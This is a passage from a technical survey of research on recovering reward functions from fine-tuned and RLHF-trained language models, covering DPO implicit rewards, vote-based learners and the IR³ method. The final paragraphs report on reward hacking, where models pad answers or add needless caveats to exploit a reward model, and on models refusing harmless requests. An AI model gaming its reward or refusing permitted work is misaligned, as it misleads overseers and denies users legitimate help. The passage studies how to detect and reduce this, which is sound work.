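The last column of the table lists these rewards. In a real example, the researchers changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct answer to a question about overtime pay. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

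However, the equivalence with inverse Q-learning does not cover the new reward, which measures how each word's probability changed in the second half of fine-tuning. A correct word that already had a high probability at the halfway point gets almost no reward. A wrong word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 gets a reward of 0.69, more than "left" does. Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it. Suppose we add a penalty of weight 1 for departing from the fine-tuned model, and the two replies continue in the same way after the second word. The best policy then makes each word's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{final}}^2/\pi_{\text{half}}$. The probability of "left", which was 50% halfway and 80% at the end, would rise to about 94%.

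### Training on the recovered reward

This extra push improved the answers in Li and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 prompts with answers, many written by other language models, and then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to the fine-tuned model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, so 50% means no improvement.

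| Base model | Relative reward on each token | Relative reward paid at the end | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

Giving the reward token by token helped a little for three of the models and a great deal for Mistral. Across the four benchmarks and four models, this version also beat two other methods that use only demonstrations in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by just a few points.

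The results in the last column fit the theory poorly. Training on the log-probability, which is the reward that the equivalence supports, gave no real improvement on AlpacaEval and made all four models worse on the other two benchmarks that used win rates. The reward that worked compares two stages of training. The researchers did not compare this reward with a known one, so although GPT-4o judged the new answers better, the results don't establish that the method recovered what the teacher was pursuing.

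Li and colleagues offer one more argument for trusting the learned reward, a theorem that bounds its error by a constant times the difference between the learner's and teacher's occupancy measures. The theorem requires a penalty on rewards, which their equivalence with fine-tuning omits. It also defines error as the difference from the optimal reward, and its proof assumes that the learner matches the teacher at the optimum. Under that assumption, the proof's equations imply that the optimal reward is the one with the smallest penalty, regardless of the teacher. If the penalty is the sum of squared rewards, that reward is zero everywhere. A small error by this measure is therefore not evidence that the learner has recovered the teacher's reward.

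### The link with preference training

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, reach a similar conclusion by another route, with the model before fine-tuning as the baseline. They connect fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers in which a judge has chosen one and rejected the other. DPO treats

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

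as the reward of an answer, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets the scale. It then adjusts the model so that chosen answers have higher rewards than rejected ones. The usual name for a reward defined in this way is an implicit reward, because the model's own probabilities determine it.

Wang and colleagues start with a learner that tries to match the teacher's state-action distribution and is penalized for departing from the base model. They rewrite this as a search over rewards, each paired with its best policy, which satisfies the formula above up to value terms. If they measure the match by total variation, the objective becomes the average of $\beta(\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the demonstrated answers, again up to value terms that they treat as constants. The base model is fixed, so its term doesn't affect the gradient, which leaves the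 fine-tuning loss.

One step in this derivation replaces the convex conjugate of total variation with the identity function. With the usual scaling, that is valid only for rewards between -1/2 and 1/2, so the argument is exact only while the model stays fairly close to the base model. The two methods also learn from different data, even though they share a formula. Unlike preference pairs, demonstrations contain no rejected answers, so they give no direct information about which of the missing answers are bad and which the teacher did not happen to write.

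The derivation also led Wang and colleagues to suggest a smaller learning rate for fine-tuning, because the penalty for leaving the base model drops out of the gradient. This raised one win rate, measured after later preference training, from 15.6% to 21.5%. The gain is useful but weak evidence for the reward interpretation, since anyone who thought ordinary fine-tuning overshoots would have predicted it too.

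### Implicit rewards and unfamiliar wording

A reward encoded in a model's probabilities should be able to rank answers the model has not seen. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer. An implicit one uses the log-ratio formula from DPO. The researchers trained both on the same preference pairs, starting from the same language models.

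Their theory explains the difference most clearly for answers of one token. Suppose training changes only the last layer and leaves the internal representations fixed. The language model has a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the score of a token is the product of its weights with the representation $h$ of the prompt. The normalising constant cancels when we compare the implicit rewards of a chosen and a rejected token, so a training step changes only the weights of those two tokens. Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" therefore leaves the implicit rewards of "sure" and "nope" exactly equal, which counts as an accuracy of 50%. An explicit model has one list of weights for all answers, so it will also rank "sure" above "nope" if the representation of "sure" resembles that of "yes".

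Razin and colleagues trained on preference pairs, so they tested the claims about fine-tuning only indirectly. If we repeat the calculation for demonstrations, the result is worse than a tie. A fine-tuning step on the answer "yes" lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose $h$ has length 1, the step has size 1, and the probabilities are 0.3 for "sure" and 0.001 for "banana". Then the score of "sure" falls by 0.3 and that of "banana" by 0.001. Measured against the model before the step, the reward for "sure" is now about 0.3 lower than the reward for "banana", although "sure" means the same as "yes". In a real network the representations also change, which may counteract this.

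The experiments let the representations change. In the simplest one, prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and the training pairs always favoured agreement. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased versions of those answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the reworded disagreements.

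On more realistic data, the gap was smaller and sometimes reversed. The table gives the average accuracy of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
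| Maths | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones mainly when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better when trained on chat and tested on maths and code. The theory does not explain this, and Razin and colleagues leave the reasons to future work.

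They also prove that an implicit reward model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$, a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer would still have a chance of less than three in a billion. This rules out a popular explanation for the gap, that the task is harder for an implicit reward model because it must be able to write good answers as well as recognise them.

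To test this, they trained models on a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, but produced no correct routes. So a model's probabilities can contain a good reward for a task even when its policy fails completely at that task.

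### Many correct answers

Even if the reward inside a clone is unreliable, a good enough clone might make that reward unnecessary. But there may be millions of correct ways to write out a proof, and a user needs only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, ask whether a learner can do as well as its teacher without imitating how the teacher chooses among correct answers. They treat a whole answer as a single action. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a policy's return is its accuracy.

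The usual assumption is that the teacher's policy belongs to a known, limited set $\Pi$. Maximum likelihood then works well. If the teacher is always right, the loss in accuracy after $m$ demonstrations is at most $6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is much like the guarantee Foster and colleagues proved for cloning in general. Joshi and colleagues instead assume only that the reward belongs to a limited set $\mathcal{R}$. The learner then has some idea of what can make an answer correct, but not of how the teacher picks one.

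They show that assuming a small set of rewards is weaker than assuming a small set of teachers when the teacher is always right. For each teacher, we can define a reward that gives 1 to every answer the teacher might write and 0 to all others. (These are versions of the copying reward.) This set of rewards is no larger than the set of teachers, and a learner that does well for every reward in it also does well for every teacher. The reverse fails because a single reward is compatible with too many teachers. Suppose there are 10 questions with 3 correct answers each, and each teacher chooses at random from some subset of the correct answers. Each question allows 7 non-empty subsets, so one reward is compatible with $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, such teachers. This number grows exponentially with the number of questions, which makes the guarantee for maximum likelihood useless.

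Maximum likelihood can then fail outright. In the researchers' example, there are two possible answers, say "left" and "right", and two candidate rewards. The strict reward accepts only "left" for every question, and the lenient one accepts both. The strict reward is the true one, so a teacher who is always correct always answers "left".

Suppose the questions ask for the way to ten million different addresses, all equally likely, and the learner has 1,000 recordings. It picks a policy that maximises the likelihood of the recordings from among all those that are optimal under at least one of the two rewards. This policy has to answer "left" to the recorded questions, but its answers to the others don't affect the likelihood. It may therefore answer "right" to all the others, which the lenient reward allows. Its accuracy would then be at most 0.01%, even though the teacher's is 100% and there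 are only two candidate rewards.

This example depends on an unlucky choice among equally likely policies, since answering "left" everywhere fits the recordings just as well. A natural fix is to allow only one policy for each reward, which picks uniformly from all the answers the reward accepts. The strict policy then gives "left" a probability of 1 and the lenient policy 1/2, so maximum likelihood chooses correctly.

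But Joshi and colleagues prove that the repaired version can also fail, even without a tie. We can construct a case with one question and 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts 11 of them and a rival reward accepts 10. They share one answer, which the teacher always gives. The true reward's policy gives that answer with probability 1/11, and the rival's gives it with probability 1/10. After 100 recordings, the rival's likelihood is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as high as the true reward's, and more recordings widen the gap. The learner therefore adopts the rival's policy, and only one in ten of its answers is correct.

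A learner that could represent this teacher's habit of always giving the same answer would have been right every time. The theorem therefore concerns a mismatch between the teacher and the policies available to the learner, like the misspecification that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues studied in robots. It does not show that fine-tuning fails in practice. A neural network usually applies what it learns from one question to similar ones, but the first counterexample assumes that the learner need not do so.

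### A learner that takes a vote

Joshi and colleagues replace likelihood with a vote among the candidate rewards. Each reward starts with a weight of 1. For a new question, the learner gives the answer with the most support, adding up the weights of all the rewards that accept it. It then sees the teacher's answer, but nobody tells it whether its own was correct. If the teacher is always right, the learner updates the weights as follows:

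- A reward that rejects the teacher's answer gets a weight of 0.
- A reward that accepts both answers keeps its weight.
- A reward that accepts the teacher's answer but rejects the learner's gets double weight.

In both counterexamples, this learner answers correctly from the first question, because the teacher's answer is the only one that both rewards support.

The doubling limits the number of mistakes in general. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the teacher's. The rewards that accept only the learner's answer therefore weigh at least as much as those that accept only the teacher's, so the weight lost in an update is at least the weight gained, and the total never rises above its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true reward always accepts the teacher's answer, and it doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which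 can't exceed the total, so

$$M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. A majority vote that drops the rejected rewards but doesn't double any can make nearly 500,000 mistakes.

For a fixed set of demonstrations, the learner runs through them once and later answers each new question with the weights it had at a randomly chosen point in the run. If the teacher is always right, the loss in accuracy is at most

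$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A million candidate rewards and 10,000 demonstrations give a loss of less than 4% with 95% confidence, no matter how many correct answers each question has. A softer update handles teachers who make mistakes, and the loss relative to the teacher may then shrink only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the learner may give $k$ answers and needs only one to be correct, a variant makes at most $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes with a perfect teacher, so nine answers reduce the limit for a million rewards from 19 to 6.

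The method closely resembles one that Syed and Schapire published in 2007, which Joshi and colleagues learned of while preparing their paper. Syed and Schapire's algorithm is for tasks with many steps and known transitions, and its rewards are weighted sums of features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature totals with the teacher's, and adjusts the weights by multiplication. The algorithm also works for questions and answers if each candidate reward is treated as a feature. The algorithm passes over the data many times, and the bound that Joshi and colleagues derive from it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ even when the teacher is perfect.

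These learners do well because their answers are good under every reward that remains plausible. They do not identify the true reward or match the teacher's policy. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme case in which every answer to every question is correct. Any policy is then perfectly accurate without any demonstrations, but if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data would let a learner reproduce a particular teacher's choices.

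The practical obstacle is computation. A reward model with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32N}$ versions. The amount of data required is reasonable because it depends on the logarithm of that number, but nobody could keep a separate weight for each version or search every possible answer for the one with the most support.

### Recovering a reward from outside

So far the learner has been the language model. We can also make a trained model the teacher and try to infer the reward behind its training. Many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after fine-tuning. Engineers first train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for departing from the fine-tuned version $\pi_0$. If this training reaches its optimum, the resulting policy $\pi_E$ satisfies

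$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Suppose RLHF raised the probability of one answer from 20% to 60% and lowered that of another from 80% to 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first answer must have scored about 0.18 higher.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider an outsider who can collect answers from both versions but has neither the reward model nor the training records. For each prompt, they take one answer from the RLHF model and four from the earlier version, and train a separate network to score the RLHF answer highest. The best possible scores equal the log-ratio in the formula, up to a constant for each prompt, so they give the reward divided by $\beta$ up to the same kind of constant. Both models stay fixed, so the difference between them remains and the network does not end up with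 a constant reward, unlike the classifier in adversarial imitation.

To check the result, the researchers used five existing reward models as ground truth, starting from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B each time. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 for every reward model, which does not match these results.) The two rewards ranked the two answers in a pair the same way 84% to 88% of the time, and their top 10% of answers overlapped by 89% to 93%. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of answers to 0.89 with 50,000, and improved little with more data.

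Beigi and colleagues then trained new policies to reproduce the RLHF model's behaviour. For each policy, they measured the KL divergence to the RLHF model, the policy's score on the true reward and how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the RLHF model's.

| Policy | KL divergence | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version, before RLHF | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Cloned from the RLHF model's answers | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
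| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO, with RLHF answers as the chosen ones | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| RLHF model itself | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The policy trained on the recovered reward closed only about half the gap in KL divergence but achieved about 94% of the gain in true reward. Cloning hardly reduced the divergence, yet it still achieved about two thirds of the gain. As with Joshi and colleagues' learner, a policy can score well without matching its teacher closely. DPO did slightly better than training on the recovered reward on every measure, so anyone who only wants to copy the model doesn't need to reconstruct its reward. The researchers concede this, but value their method because it produces a separate reward that people can inspect.

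The test was favourable in one respect, because each RLHF model was trained in the way the formula describes. A company's model may have gone through several stages of training with different rewards, in which case a single reward might not explain the change. The ground truth was the score of a reward model, which only approximates what people want, so a perfect reconstruction would include all of that model's flaws.

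A model trained with RLHF may learn to exploit flaws in its reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, it may pad its answers because the reward model favours length. To find such flaws, Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into many small features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity with a few active features at a time. They then looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to the reward of known hacked answers. For a model with a bias towards length, they found 22 such features, which fell into four groups: wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

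When a hacked answer was compared with one that was not hacked, the total contribution of such features was higher for the hacked answer in 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the type of hacking. The researchers also retrained models with a penalty on the suspicious features. In one test, this reduced the share of harmless requests that a model refused from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased the share of harmful requests it refused.

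The search needs about 100 to 500 answers that someone has already identified as hacked. An auditor who does not know what a particular kind of hacking looks like cannot collect these examples, and could have an accurate copy of the reward without noticing what is wrong with it.
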